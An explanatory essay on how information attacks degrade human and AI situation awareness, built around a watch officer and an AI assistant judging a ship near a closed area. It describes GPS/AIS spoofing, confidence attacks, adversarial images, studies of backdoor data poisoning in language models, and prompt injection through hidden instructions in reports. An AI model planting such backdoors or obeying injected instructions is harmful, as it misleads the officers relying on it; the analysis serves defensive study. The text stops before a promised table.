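# Human and AI situation awareness under information attack

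## Situation awareness, confidence and information attacks

Situation awareness means knowing what is going on well enough to act on it. The term comes from human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines. *Situation Awareness Information Dominance & Information Warfare* (Endsley and Jones, 1997), a report for the US Air Force, traces it to research from the late 1980s and early 1990s, mostly on fighter pilots. An information attack is a deliberate attempt to damage the accuracy of someone's picture of a situation or their confidence in it. Commanders have long tried to do this to each other. The target may now also be a human-AI team, in which one or more people and AI systems contribute to the same decision. An opponent can attack either the people or the AI systems.

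### A ship near a closed area

A watch officer at a coastal operations centre may have to judge whether a merchant ship has entered waters that a navy has closed to traffic. The officer has the ship's self-reported position, coastal radar tracks, and written reports from patrol crews, port offices and other vessels. An AI assistant combines this evidence into one estimate, such as "inside the closed area, 80% confidence". The officer then decides whether to radio the ship, send a patrol boat or leave it alone.

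A ship reports its own position through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), a transponder that automatically sends the ship's identity and position to other ships and coastal authorities. In 2000, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a requirement that ships of 300 gross tonnage and upwards carry AIS on international voyages, according to IMO's *AIS transponders*. AIS has little defence against false broadcasts. The US Maritime Administration (MARAD) describes it as open, unencrypted and unprotected.

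A ship can also broadcast a false position without its crew intending to, because AIS transmits whatever position the ship's GPS receiver supplies. Spoofing is the sending of false signals that a receiver or sensor takes for real ones. In *GPS Jamming Can Be Solved With Existing Satcom Signals*, the engineer Zak Kassas describes how a spoofed position spreads through AIS from one receiver to nearby vessels, shore authorities and commercial tracking services. Radar measures an echo from the hull, so it needs no transmission from the ship.

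A problem similar to the officer's arose in November 2026 outside the Strait of Hormuz, where US forces were blockading Iranian shipping. According to gCaptain's *Fake Iran Tanker Highlights Uncertainty Around Hormuz Traffic* (2026), a vessel purporting to be an Iranian supertanker, the Khat Shekan, appeared on some tracking platforms on a Sunday, and by Monday its signals put it beyond the blockade. Analysts thought the position was very likely fake and doubted that the ship existed. It had no permanent IMO number, a search on its radio identity number returned nothing, it had no recorded voyages before that Sunday, and several other tracking services did not show it. These checks of paperwork and history make a strong case against the ship's existence, but a radar track or a sighting from the right place could have settled the matter faster.

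### Perception, comprehension and projection

The standard definition of situation awareness, which the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley published in 1988, has three levels. Level 1 is perception of the relevant things in the environment. For the watch officer, this means noticing the ship's symbol on the display, its course and speed, the radar echo nearby and the time on the latest patrol report. Level 2 is comprehension, which means working out what those things mean for one's goals. The officer concludes that the symbol and the echo are the same vessel, that its position lies inside the boundary, and that it has no permission to be there. Level 3 is projection, which here means predicting that the ship, on its present course, will reach the centre of the closed area in, say, twenty minutes.

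The levels can fail separately. Endsley and Jones note that a novice may perceive everything an expert does and still be much worse at putting it together. Errors at one level also carry into the levels above it, so an officer who starts from a false position can reason correctly and still reach a false conclusion and a false forecast.

An opponent can attack any of the three levels of situation awareness, which are perception, comprehension and projection. For perception, Endsley and Jones list denying information, supplying false information, overloading the enemy with data and delaying what arrives. Their example for comprehension is the Allied landing in Normandy in 1944. The Germans had information that pointed to Normandy, but the Allies had invented an army corps, complete with fake radio traffic, and encouraged the belief that General Patton would lead the invasion. German commanders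 interpreted what they knew as signs of a landing at Calais and positioned their forces accordingly. The feint is an old way to attack projection.

A false picture of the situation matters more under time pressure, because people then seldom make the slow comparison of options that might expose it. Endsley and Jones cite a 1993 study of 183 decisions by tactical commanders, in which 95% rested on recognising the kind of situation and drawing the response from memory. Once the commander has classified the situation, the action follows almost at once. Good awareness does not guarantee a good result, since the person may lack the means or the skill to use it. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, reports a moderate association between awareness and task performance.

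### What an AI system and a team can be aware of

In 1997, Endsley and Jones reserved the term "situation awareness" for people. In their view, information in a technical system was only data until a person took it in and assessed it. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review by a committee of specialists in human factors, AI and military operations, applied the term to AI systems as well. An AI system with situation awareness in this sense keeps an up-to-date model of its surroundings, its task, its human teammates, and its own performance and limits. The committee called this last part self-awareness, but added that it does not imply any form of consciousness.

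In the example, the assistant's situation awareness therefore consists of two estimates. The first is where the ship is and where it is going. The second is how reliable the first estimate is, which the assistant expresses as the 80% beside its answer. These estimates can go wrong independently. An assistant may place the ship correctly but report far too little confidence, or place it ten miles off and report 95% confidence.

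Team situation awareness is the degree to which every team member has the awareness their own job requires. It falls short if the officer who needs the latest patrol report has not seen it, even if the assistant has. Shared situation awareness covers the things that more than one member must know and that they should agree on. The officer and the assistant both need to know the ship's position, the boundary and roughly how far to trust each source, but the officer does not need every raw radar return.

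Two team members who share a task may both be right about the situation, one may be right and the other wrong, or both may be wrong in different ways. In the last two cases, good communication will reveal that their pictures of the situation differ. Endsley and Jones call it most dangerous when both members hold the same false picture, because they have no disagreement that would reveal the error. They give the example of a two-person fighter crew who carry on with a shared error until an alarm warns of a mountain that should not have been on their path.

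The National Academies committee expected many mismatches between how people and AI systems understand a situation, because they have different sensors and interpret information differently. It wanted better displays to reduce these mismatches, which is sensible for ordinary work. Under attack, however, a mismatch may be the only warning a team gets. Agreement is useful evidence only if it rests on independent sources, meaning sources whose errors do not share a cause, so that one attack is unlikely to corrupt them all. For example, an officer looking at the AIS display and an assistant reading the same feed will agree about a spoofed ship.

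### Right or wrong, sure or unsure

Endsley and Jones treat confidence as a separate and critical element of awareness. It depends on how much people trust the sensors, colleagues or organisations that supplied the information, and how much they trust their own interpretation of it. Drawing on Christ, McKeever and Huff (1994), they combine good and poor awareness with high and low confidence. The grid below applies the four combinations to the watch officer.

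| | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| **Good awareness** | The officer acts, most likely with a good result. The patrol boat meets the ship where it really is. | The officer holds back and asks for more reports while the ship sails on into the closed area. |
| **Poor awareness** | The officer acts boldly on a false position. The boat goes to empty water, or its crew confronts a ship that has done nothing wrong. | The officer holds back, looks for more information and may avert a bad outcome. |

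The confident false picture is the worst of the four. It leads to wrong actions and ends the search for information that might have exposed the error, since people look further mainly when they are unsure. It also spreads, because other people take the officer's certainty as evidence. Endsley and Jones describe something similar in a 1996 training exercise, in which teams had to find objects, fly a simulated bombing mission and reach a rendezvous on time. In the ineffective teams, one member who strongly believed a false picture, or who badly lacked confidence, tended to lead the others astray and take up the group's effort.

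People who know that their picture of a situation is poor can protect themselves. In a 1990 study of air combat, poor awareness did not necessarily lead to poor performance if the pilots recognised the problem and changed their behaviour. This is reasonable support for the grid, but the grid is based on reasoning and some observations, not on an experiment that varied all four cells. It also simplifies awareness, which comes in degrees.

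The doubted true picture does its harm through delay. How much uncertainty people will accept depends on the time they have and on what a mistake would cost, and a little arithmetic makes the dependence plain. Let *p* be the officer's confidence that the ship is inside the area, *C* the cost of sending the boat when the ship is not there, and *L* the cost of failing to send it when the ship is there. Sending the boat has the lower expected cost when

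(1 − *p*) × *C* < *p* × *L*, that is, when *p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*).

If a missed intrusion is three times as bad as a wasted trip, the officer should send the boat when they are more than 25% confident that the ship is there. If a mistaken interception could start a fight, and so is nine times as bad as a missed intrusion, the threshold rises to 90%. An opponent could then keep the officer from acting by lowering their confidence from 92% to 85%, without having to prove that the ship is absent.

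The grid suggests two aims for an attacker facing a team that is right and sure of it. The attacker can make the team's picture false while leaving its confidence high, or leave the picture true and remove its confidence. An input attack falsifies, hides or floods the data that a person or AI system receives. A confidence attack makes its target too sure of a false picture or too doubtful of a true one. The two often occur together. If the analysts were right, the Khat Shekan signals were an input attack, though not a very convincing one. But the same analysts thought Tehran might be sending a message about how much harder it could make traffic to monitor, as gCaptain reported. Even if experts expose a fake within a day, it can still leave them less sure of the next genuine track.

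Even when the officer rightly doubts a poor picture (the bottom right cell of the grid), waiting has drawbacks. Information goes out of date, and an opponent who only needs an hour's delay may be satisfied with any kind of doubt.

### Calibration and automation bias

As a remedy, Endsley and Jones propose that people attach the correct amount of confidence to their picture of the situation. The match between stated confidence and accuracy is usually called calibration. Claims held with 80% confidence, for example, should be right 80% of the time. Measuring calibration takes many judgments, so the assistant's judgment about a single ship can't show whether it is well calibrated.

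An opponent can make an AI assistant overconfident without tampering with the assistant itself. Suppose that in peacetime the assistant makes 100 estimates at 80% confidence and 80 of them are right. An opponent then falsifies the evidence behind 25 of the next 100 estimates, and the assistant doesn't notice and gets all 25 wrong. If 80% of the other 75 are still right, only 60 of the 100 are right, but the assistant still displays 80% confidence beside each one. A good peacetime record is therefore weak evidence of how far to trust the same system in a contested area.

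Whether a false estimate does damage depends partly on how carefully the officer checks it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The National Academies committee described people who anchor on an AI system's recommendation and only then gather information to agree or disagree with it, so their judgment is no longer a separate check. By attacking the assistant's inputs, an opponent can therefore also attack the officer's confidence without ever addressing the officer.

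### Attacks, faults and honest errors

On the night of 29 January 2026, ships approaching the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach began reporting that they had lost GPS. The AIS positions of at least seven vessels jumped, and one large container ship briefly appeared to be travelling at more than 100 knots. Haley and Goward (2026), in *GPS Interference Off California Offers Warning for Global Shipping*, call the jumps consistent with spoofing. The likely cause was a GPS test at a nearby military range. The US Coast Guard publishes a monthly schedule of such tests, but many mariners may not have known of this one.

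A watch officer that night could not have told from the AIS display alone whether an opponent was at work. An attack differs from a fault in intent, which the data does not show. Kassas sorts GPS interference by origin into military activity, criminal exploitation and accidental misuse, but these categories overlap from the victim's side. A force that jams GPS to counter drones may have no interest in the merchant ships whose receivers it also disables. In 2025 the Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC), which advises merchant shipping, told crews in the Red Sea and the Strait of Hormuz not to rely entirely on electronic navigation and to cross-check the ship's position by traditional means. This guidance applies whatever the origin of the interference.

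After that first check, the cause matters a good deal. An opponent, unlike a broken receiver, can wait until the officer is busy and can plant a written report that agrees with the false position. A second source that confirms the first is reassuring if the cause is a fault, but if an attack is possible, the officer also has to ask who could have tampered with both.

Attacks also differ in how easily people notice them. The National Academies committee contrasted obvious attacks, such as the shutdown of a trusted sensor, with subtle ones on the integrity of the data flowing into a system. Jamming, which drowns satellite signals in noise, is usually obvious. An expert witness told a UK parliamentary hearing that it affected 970 ships a day in the Strait of Hormuz in June 2026, according to The National's *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (2026). The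 same article describes spoofing as even more dangerous, because it tricks receivers into reporting false locations. In terms of the grid, a spoofed crew may have full confidence in a poor picture, while a jammed crew generally knows that its picture is poor.

AI systems also make errors that nobody caused on purpose. In 2022 the National Academies committee listed brittleness, meaning poor performance in situations unlike the training data, and hidden biases that come from limited or skewed data. One of its examples was a system that had learned one adversary's tactics and would do poorly against another. The committee also cited a study of ten widely used datasets in which an average of 3.4% of the labels were wrong. It was describing the AI of that time, but the distinction between accidental and deliberate errors still holds. If an opponent plants bad data, this is called data poisoning,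 and the resulting error may look exactly like an accidental one. An opponent may also discover an accidental weakness and attack the system by steering it into that weakness.

### What the National Academies asked for in 2022

The US Air Force Research Laboratory asked the National Academies what research the military would need before it could have people and AI systems work together in multi-domain operations. These operations combine action on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace, so they draw on large volumes of data from many separate systems. The National Academies committee found several gaps, including a lack of methods for detecting and overcoming attacks on situation awareness.

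In its Objective 4-2, the committee responded to this gap by calling for methods that improve people's ability to detect and deflect adversarial attacks on the integrity, accuracy and confidence of information, and that account for human decision biases and potential biases in AI. Data have integrity if nobody has altered them in transit, and accuracy if they match the world. A spoofed position can pass every integrity test because it arrives exactly as the ship sent it, and still be false. An attack on confidence may leave the data both intact and accurate.

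Under this wording, people detect the attacks, and AI appears mainly as something an attack can mislead. A companion request, Objective 8-2, dealt with adversaries who exploit the biases of people and AI systems together. The committee concluded that detecting and preventing information attacks were among the significant challenges for AI development.

According to *Decision-Making Amid Information Threats* (2025), research on human information processing and decision-making, including human factors research, had scarcely examined the specific effects of information-based threats. More studies had tested how well people tell true information from false, but they lacked real-world context and consequences.

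## How false inputs mislead people and AI systems

Watch officers work with bad data every day, even when nobody is attacking. Feeds lag, software crashes, and somebody takes a receiver down for maintenance without telling anyone. *Disruptions, Interruptions and Information Attack* (Endsley and Jones, 2001) tried to describe how an attack looks to people who are used to these faults. (This is Debra Jones, not the W. M. Jones who co-wrote the 1997 report.) Endsley and Jones's model covers disruptions to how people find and sort information, to their attention, to their interpretation, and to their confidence, which the next section takes up. They based the model on earlier research and on observations at facilities set up to detect information attacks, and they called it preliminary. It offers sensible hypotheses about what goes wrong, but no measurements of how often that happens.

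### Finding and sorting information

Before judging a situation, the officer has to find the relevant data, sort it and fit it to what they already know. This is harder when information arrives too fast, late or in poor order, or when sources disagree. The officer may then leave out something important and misunderstand the situation, or take so long to understand it that little time remains for the decision.

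False ships on the AIS display don't have to be convincing to waste an officer's time. If an opponent adds 200 of them and the officer takes 15 seconds to dismiss each one, they use up 50 minutes, while the real ship near the closed area goes unexamined. An AI assistant can sort them faster, but it can also be overwhelmed. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* warns that an opponent could flood decision-support systems with noisy data and leave commanders with a less clear picture than before.

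Endsley and Jones call disagreement between sources a major cue of an attack, but they expect people to miss it because sensors that use different technologies disagree all the time. For example, radar and AIS rarely put a ship in exactly the same spot. People tend to respond to disagreement by discounting one of the sources, which may well be the accurate one.

### Attention

Normally, the officer's goals determine what they look for, and new data can make them change those goals. An interruption breaks this cycle. People often fixate on the interrupting task, and the others drop out of short-term memory. They then misjudge how important the interruption is because they no longer have the other tasks in mind to compare it with.

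Investigators have traced many aviation accidents to interruptions. But interruptions are so common in the cockpit that a deliberate one may not stand out. An attacker could interrupt the officer with a false distress call from the far end of the sector. The officer could then miss the moment when the ship near the closed area crosses the boundary, even if all the data about that ship is accurate.

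### Why people explain attacks away

People mostly recognise situations from memory, so an attacker can insert cues that suggest a harmless situation, such as maintenance or a forgotten password, or withhold the one cue that does not fit. Once people accept a harmless explanation, they tend to interpret later evidence to fit it. Endsley and Jones base this point on Jones's earlier research on errors in air traffic control.

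Explaining away a single oddity is usually reasonable. Suppose that an attack causes one in every hundred disagreements between AIS and radar at the officer's centre, and faults cause the rest. The odds of an attack are then 1 to 99. Bayes' rule shows how a further cue should change them:

odds after the cue = odds before × (how often the cue occurs in attacks ÷ how often it occurs in faults)

If the cue is three times as common in attacks as in faults, the odds of an attack rise to 3 to 99, a probability of about 3%. An officer who blames the receiver will be right about 97 times out of 100. If an attacker imitates a fault perfectly, the cue is equally common in attacks and faults and provides no information about which one occurred.

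An officer who explains away each cue separately can miss an attack that the cues together make likely. If the initial chance of an attack is one in a hundred, five independent cues that each triple the odds multiply them by 243, which makes an attack about 71% likely. An officer who goes back to one in a hundred after each cue never gets above 3%. If one broken receiver could produce all five cues, they are not independent and count for much less. This is why it matters that, in the 2001 model, people ask whether a problem stands alone or is connected to other events.

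Routine problems can also hide an attack. According to Haley and Goward, the local harbour safety committee did not record a GPS test as the likely cause of the Los Angeles interference until six days later. If an attack happened on the night of such a test, people could easily blame the test. The Atlantic Council expects a similar problem in AI-enabled military systems. As these systems grow more complex, accidents become normal, and foreign interference becomes harder to distinguish from a system failure.

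### A fabricated video in a NATO exercise

In late 2025, two NATO bodies, Allied Command Transformation and the NATO Communications and Information Agency, ran an exercise on how AI-made content affects operational planning. Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection, supplied the fakes. According to *Reality Defender Joins NATO's Cognitive Warfare Experimentation*, by Rauschenbach, the company's head of public sector business, experienced war planners had access to trusted analytical tools and detailed, verified reports that there was no imminent threat. They also had access to hostile AI tools and a fabricated news video. Under time pressure, they repeatedly ignored the accurate reports in favour of the video and ordered military action in a fictional region because of it.

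This fits the 2001 model, because the planners had conflicting sources and discounted the wrong ones. But Rauschenbach does not say how many planners took part, how many runs there were, what share of the planners acted on the video or how much time they had. The account also mentions no comparison group that got the same reports without the video, so readers cannot tell how many planners would have ordered action anyway. The company concludes from the result that armed forces need automated deepfake detection, and it had a commercial interest in that result.

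NATO does not appear to have published a result. NATO Allied Command Transformation says only that its cognitive warfare concept will inform future war games and experiments. Biometric Update's *With NATO experiment, Reality Defender exposes military’s deepfake weakness* relies entirely on the company's post, but adds a detail the company does not give, that the planners' task was to tell the good AI from the bad. This matters because it would be much more worrying if the planners fell for a fake while looking for fakes than if they had no warning. The exercise is therefore evidence that experienced people can give a fabricated video more weight than accurate reports, but it does not show how often they do.

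### Four routes into an AI system

An AI assistant can also reason correctly from false data. The table applies four routes of attack to the ship near the closed area. The fourth route has two forms because a document can mislead a language model with false claims or hidden instructions.

| Route | What the attacker must control | What the assistant concludes | What the officer sees |
|---|---|---|---|
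| Spoofed or decoyed sensor | A transmitter within range, or an object that the sensor will detect | The ship is outside the area | A normal symbol on a smooth track |
| Crafted image | The image file or the ship's surface, and some knowledge of the model | A tanker in a patrol photo is a fishing boat | A label, and perhaps an ordinary-looking photo |
| Data poisoning | Part of the material from which the model learned | The right answer, until a trigger appears | An assistant with a good test record |
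| False document | One report or web page that the assistant will read | The ship has permission to be there | A fluent summary that cites a source |
| Prompt injection | The same, with wording that the model will obey | Whatever the hidden instruction leads to | A summary with nothing visibly missing |

### Spoofed and decoyed sensors

Spoofing a GPS receiver often starts with jamming. Ramsey Faragher, who heads the Royal Institute of Navigation, describes the sequence in Yachting Monthly's *Navigating blind*. Powerful noise first hides the real satellites, so the receiver loses them and goes back to searching for anything that resembles their signals. It then finds the spoofed signal, which is stronger than the noise, locks on and starts using its data. The receiver has worked as designed at every step, so the assistant gets a well-formed position report with nothing to mark it as false.

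False positions can also suggest false intentions. *Electronic Fog of War* (Schuler, 2026) reports that in March 2026, ships off the United Arab Emirates falsely appeared to be sailing in straight lines towards the Strait of Hormuz. Jamming typically makes ships appear to cluster at a single point, which looks wrong at a glance, but a straight line towards a strait looks like a real voyage. An AI assistant that projects courses forward would predict that the ships were going to pass through the strait. The tracking company MarineTraffic found that the tracks conflicted with the ships' reported headings. A ship's heading normally comes from its compass, so GPS spoofing does not affect it.

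Sometimes the ship's operator is the attacker. Before the war, tankers carrying sanctioned Iranian oil often spoofed their positions or took on the identities of demolished ships, according to gCaptain. Crews may also be victims. Faragher told Yachting Monthly of speculation that Iran may have used spoofing to make crews believe they were outside Iranian waters when they were already inside. Nobody has confirmed this, but a crew deceived this way could sincerely report a lawful position to the watch officer from inside a closed area.

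A decoy works differently because the sensor's reading is genuine. A small boat with a good radar reflector can return an echo like that of a much larger ship. The radar measures the echo and its position correctly, but the assistant or officer may misidentify what produced it. Radar is a useful check on AIS, but an opponent can still use a decoy to mislead those who rely on it.

Windward, a maritime intelligence company, recorded an average of 5,131 GPS jamming incidents a day worldwide in the third quarter of 2026, according to PortNews' *Danish university researcher urges seafarers to learn navigation without GPS*. The jamming affected 124,235 vessels, 11.7% more than in the previous quarter. These figures don't cover spoofing, which is harder to count because a crew that believes a false position won't know to report it. Faragher attributes two groundings and one collision in 2025 to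 satellite-navigation interference, at a total cost of close to $100 million.

A mistake about a ship's position can also have military consequences. By 11 November 2026, US forces enforcing the blockade of Iran had redirected nearly 150 commercial vessels and disabled five, according to JMIC (2026). There is no sign that spoofing misled them in those cases, but such actions can follow from a judgment about where a ship is and where it is going.

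### Small crafted changes to images

An image classifier turns the brightness of each pixel into a score for each possible label. In the simplest kind, the score is a weighted sum:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

Suppose a model scores an image by multiplying the brightness of each pixel, *x*, by a weight, *w*, and adding up the results. The image has 10,000 pixels, brightness runs from 0 to 255, and every weight is either +0.001 or −0.001. If an attacker changes every pixel by 2, always in the direction that raises the score for "fishing boat", the score rises by 10,000 × 0.001 × 2 = 20. If random noise raises or lowers each pixel by 2, most of the effects cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.2. A person would barely notice either change, but the attacker's moves the score about 100 times as far.

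Modern classifiers are more complex than weighted sums, but they respond to very small changes in a similar enough way that the same trick works. Researchers have known of it in neural networks since at least 2013. The attacker needs the model's weights or a similar model to practise on, and must then either alter the image between the camera and the classifier or paint the pattern on the ship, where it has to work despite distance, glare and rain. These difficulties may be why the evidence comes mainly from laboratories.

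The officer can catch this attack if the display includes the photograph, because a tanker with a few odd patches of paint still looks like a tanker to a person. But if the display shows only "fishing boat, 94%", the officer has nothing to check the label against.

### Data poisoning and the 250-document study

A language model learns from billions of pages, many of them from the public web, so anyone who publishes a page may supply some of its training data. An attacker can use this to plant a backdoor. The model then does what the attacker wants when a particular trigger appears in its input, and otherwise behaves normally. Ordinary tests will miss the backdoor unless they happen to include the trigger.

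In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in earlier research that an attacker must poison a fixed share of the training data. That would make the largest models the hardest to poison. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish.

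A hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size. The larger models learned from far more clean text, so the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and only 0.00016% for the largest. The poisoned models wrote normally until they saw the trigger, then wrote gibberish. The trigger raised the perplexity of their text, which is roughly how unpredictable it is, by more than 200. A rise of more than 50 meant that the text had noticeably degraded.

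The backdoor made the models produce gibberish, but it did not make them lie, argue for a side or take any action. An officer whose assistant suddenly produced gibberish would at least know that something was wrong. The study did not test whether the backdoor would survive post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into a useful assistant. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor the researchers planted, which switched the model's output from English to German.

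The study tested only models that are small by the standards of today's leading systems, so it does not support the claim by ExecutiveGov, a news site on US government business, that 250 documents can plant a backdoor in a language model "of any size". Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It adds that attackers' main difficulty is getting their chosen pages into the training data. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could make that page longer.

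In a later experiment, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned the initial training text of models with up to 4 billion parameters, then used clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor survived the clean training, and the agents issued the attacker's command when the trigger appeared. On ordinary tests, they did as well as clean models. Ordinary text that could occur naturally in the victim's own work was a more effective trigger than a rare string of symbols. With the ordinary text, the largest model issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on about 93% of test prompts, compared with about 10% with the symbols.

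The poison that produced these results made up 0.1% of the training text, or about 100 million tokens (words or parts of words), far more than the roughly 420,000 tokens in the 250 documents. Some attacks still succeeded when poison made up only 0.0005% of the text, or about 500,000 tokens.

Clean post-training sometimes helps. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a backdoor, planted during fine-tuning, that initially worked more than 90% of the time. A later round of clean preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, switched it off. Hu and colleagues found that the same kind of training made almost no difference. One possible reason is that their preference data was unrelated to the planted command, so it didn't teach the model to stop following it. If that is right, cleaning works best when the defender can guess roughly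 what the attacker planted.

The danger to the officer is a reasonable extrapolation from these experiments, none of which planted a backdoor that makes a system misreport a ship's position. If a certain ship's name were the trigger, the assistant could handle every other vessel correctly for months and then falsely report that this one had permission to enter. An attacker may not need a secret phrase. In an example from the Modern War Institute at West Point, reported by ExecutiveGov, an opponent alters the appearance of its vehicles in the images used to train a target-identification system.

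### False documents and hidden instructions

An attacker who cannot reach an AI system's training data may still be able to write something the system will read. AI systems that support military decisions generally work better with more data. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* says this encourages armed forces to combine their own sensor data and secret intelligence with commercial and public sources. Using public sources gives attackers more chances to insert false information, because anyone can publish a web page, while secret data may be hard for an opponent to alter. The article names the US military's Maven Smart System, which helps with targeting decisions in the Iran conflict, and says that Russia, China and Israel are adopting similar systems.

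Some groups already publish material intended to influence AI models. ExecutiveGov cites a study of the Pravda network, a set of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts that tried to get AI models to repeat Russian propaganda. Follow-up research found that popular chatbots cited websites linked to the network. These citations show that the material reached the chatbots, but they don't prove that the chatbots treated its claims as true.

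An incident earlier in 2026, caused by an error rather than an attacker, shows how far an AI system's false report can travel. CNN reported it in September, citing four anonymous sources, and The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* retells the details. A US military analyst asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot drew on classified and public material and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for nuclear weapons. The analyst didn't notice the mistake, used AI again to format the report, and sent it up the chain of command.

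The report looked like any other, and commanders treated it as accurate. Aircraft were in the air and boarding teams were getting ready before officials examined the report more closely and stopped the operation. An attacker could try to cause the same result by planting a document for the chatbot to find. In either case, the commanders would have seen a normal report with no trace of how its conclusion came about.

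Prompt injection is more direct. A language model receives its user's question, its standing instructions and the documents it has fetched as one stream of text. Training teaches it to treat them differently, but nothing in the text forces it to. A written report on the ship might contain a line, invisible on the officer's screen, that tells the assistant to leave out the latest patrol report. The resulting summary could then mislead the officer even if every sentence in it were true. ExecutiveGov describes experiments in which researchers used hidden instructions to make ChatGPT leak personal data from a Google Drive account and to hijack a smart home system. These were consumer products, so the results are weak evidence of how often the attack would work on a current military system.

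### Attacks on several feeds at once

Accurate inputs can offset a single false one. Suppose the ship is really outside the closed area, and the assistant starts with even odds that it is inside. The assistant treats AIS, radar and a patrol report as independent sources, and each one multiplies the odds by 4 in favour of whatever it indicates. The assistant's confidence that the ship is inside then depends on how many sources the attacker has falsified.

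| Falsified sources | Odds that the ship is inside | Assistant's confidence that it is inside |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 64 | 1.5% |
| One | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| Two | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| All three | 64 to 1 | 98.5% |

With one false source, the assistant still rates the correct answer as more likely, and the officer can see that the sources disagree. With two, it shows an 80% probability that the ship is inside, the same figure it would show if the ship really were inside and an uncompromised sensor had failed. With all three, the sources agree and the assistant reports a false answer with near certainty, so the display is most reassuring to the officer when every source is false.

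A single attack can falsify several sources at once. One spoofed GPS signal can corrupt both a ship's AIS report and the position that a patrol boat records for its own sighting. During the January interference near Los Angeles, ships, aircraft and fixed reference stations all recorded anomalies within the same hour. Land forces have similar hidden dependencies. Major General Paul Tedman, a former head of UK Space Command, told the UK parliamentary hearing that 3,000 systems in an army brigade rely on space-based systems, according to The National.

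A coordinated attack uses several methods that support each other, though they need not all convey the same false information. Attackers might falsify the AIS track, delay the patrol report that contradicts it, and send a message saying that the coastal radar is under maintenance. The message gives the officer an innocent reason to ignore the one sensor that is still accurate.

In March 2026, the European Union's maritime security centre for the region reported heavy GPS and AIS spoofing around Hormuz, as well as disruptions to communications and radar, according to Schuler. It advised crews to rely more on radar and on what they could see. Since radar was also affected, crews were losing some of their fallback along with their main system, though nothing in the report shows that the disruptions were part of a single plan.

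Attackers can also coordinate false inputs over time. In *AI-Against-AI Conflict in Distributed Tactical Autonomy*, Imani and Lan (2026) consider teams of uncrewed aircraft that decide, act and observe in repeated cycles. They argue that small, well-hidden manipulations of what the aircraft observe and tell each other can build up over these cycles until the team suddenly breaks down, even though no component has visibly failed. This is a position paper and reports no experiment. Small changes would also add up in the ship example. If an attacker shifts the reported position by 100 metres every ten minutes, each report agrees well with the one before, but after five hours the ship is three kilometres from where the officer thinks it is.

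Attacks like these are harder than falsifying a single input because the attacker needs access to more systems, and the false data must match in time, place and detail. The Khat Shekan failed this test because it had no history or registration. Each additional feed gives the attacker another chance to make a mistake, but somebody has to compare the feeds to catch it.

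## How attacks change confidence

Suppose the watch officer learns one morning that three of last night's AIS tracks were fake. Several hundred others were accurate, but the officer now hesitates to use tonight's track of the ship near the closed area because it comes from the same feed. The attacker has damaged the officer's confidence in every track from that feed by falsifying three.

### Doubt about a sound source

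In their 2001 model, Endsley and Jones describe two ways an attacker can make people doubt information. The attacker can corrupt part of it, or lead people to believe that its source is faulty or compromised. Either way, people become less likely to act on the information and spend more time trying to confirm or refute it.

These reactions are sensible if the source is bad. If the source is sound, the officer has accurate information but can't make good use of it. Endsley and Jones consider attacks on confidence very hard to detect. One likely reason is that anyone who checked tonight's track would find nothing wrong with it. Another is that an officer who holds back and asks for more reports seems careful.

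Some senior officers worry about the same effect on a much larger scale. In August 2026, Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, warned that hostile actors with simple AI tools are undermining military and civilian leaders' confidence in digital information. He expected this to make it harder for the United States to unite its efforts to deter or resist an attack, according to Defense One's *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*. A US military counter-intelligence official told the outlet that every source of information would become increasingly suspect. Both officials gave informed opinions but no measurements.

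The same article describes intelligence displays that combine dozens or even thousands of data sources and update every 15 minutes. An operator who hears that one source is compromised may not know which parts of the display depend on it, and could easily discount all of them.

People also reject real evidence because they know that fakes exist. Researchers at University College Cork studied deepfakes in the Russo-Ukrainian war in 2023 and found that some people doubted real videos of the fighting or wrongly called them deepfakes, according to GovConWire's *Iran & US Adversaries Using AI-Generated Misinformation to Distort Conflicts* (2026). This second-hand account gives no figure for how often this happened, and it is evidence that the effect exists, but not that it is common among people with access to military sources.

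A ship's operator could exploit this kind of doubt without making a fake. If a patrol crew photographs the ship inside the closed area, the operator can claim that AI generated the photo. The officer may then have to spend time establishing where the photo came from.

### How doubt can stop a decision

Suppose that the AIS feed, if it is sound, implies a 90% chance that the ship is in the closed area. On the other evidence alone, the officer would put the chance at 20%. The officer also thinks there is a 30% chance that the feed is worthless, meaning that its reports have nothing to do with where the ship is. The overall estimate is an average of 90% and 20%, weighted by how likely the feed is to be sound or worthless:

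0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69, or 69%.

If a mistaken interception is three times as bad as a missed intrusion, the officer should send the patrol boat only when they are more than 75% confident. They would have sent it at 90% confidence, but at 69% they hold back. The track is the same as before, so only the officer's doubt has changed the decision. Any doubt above about 21% would have stopped them from sending the boat.

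The table shows how the estimate falls as doubt grows. The last column shows the estimate after adding a fresh radar track that agrees with the feed. This assumes the radar is independent of the feed and its track multiplies the odds by 4, as in the earlier example of attacks on several feeds.

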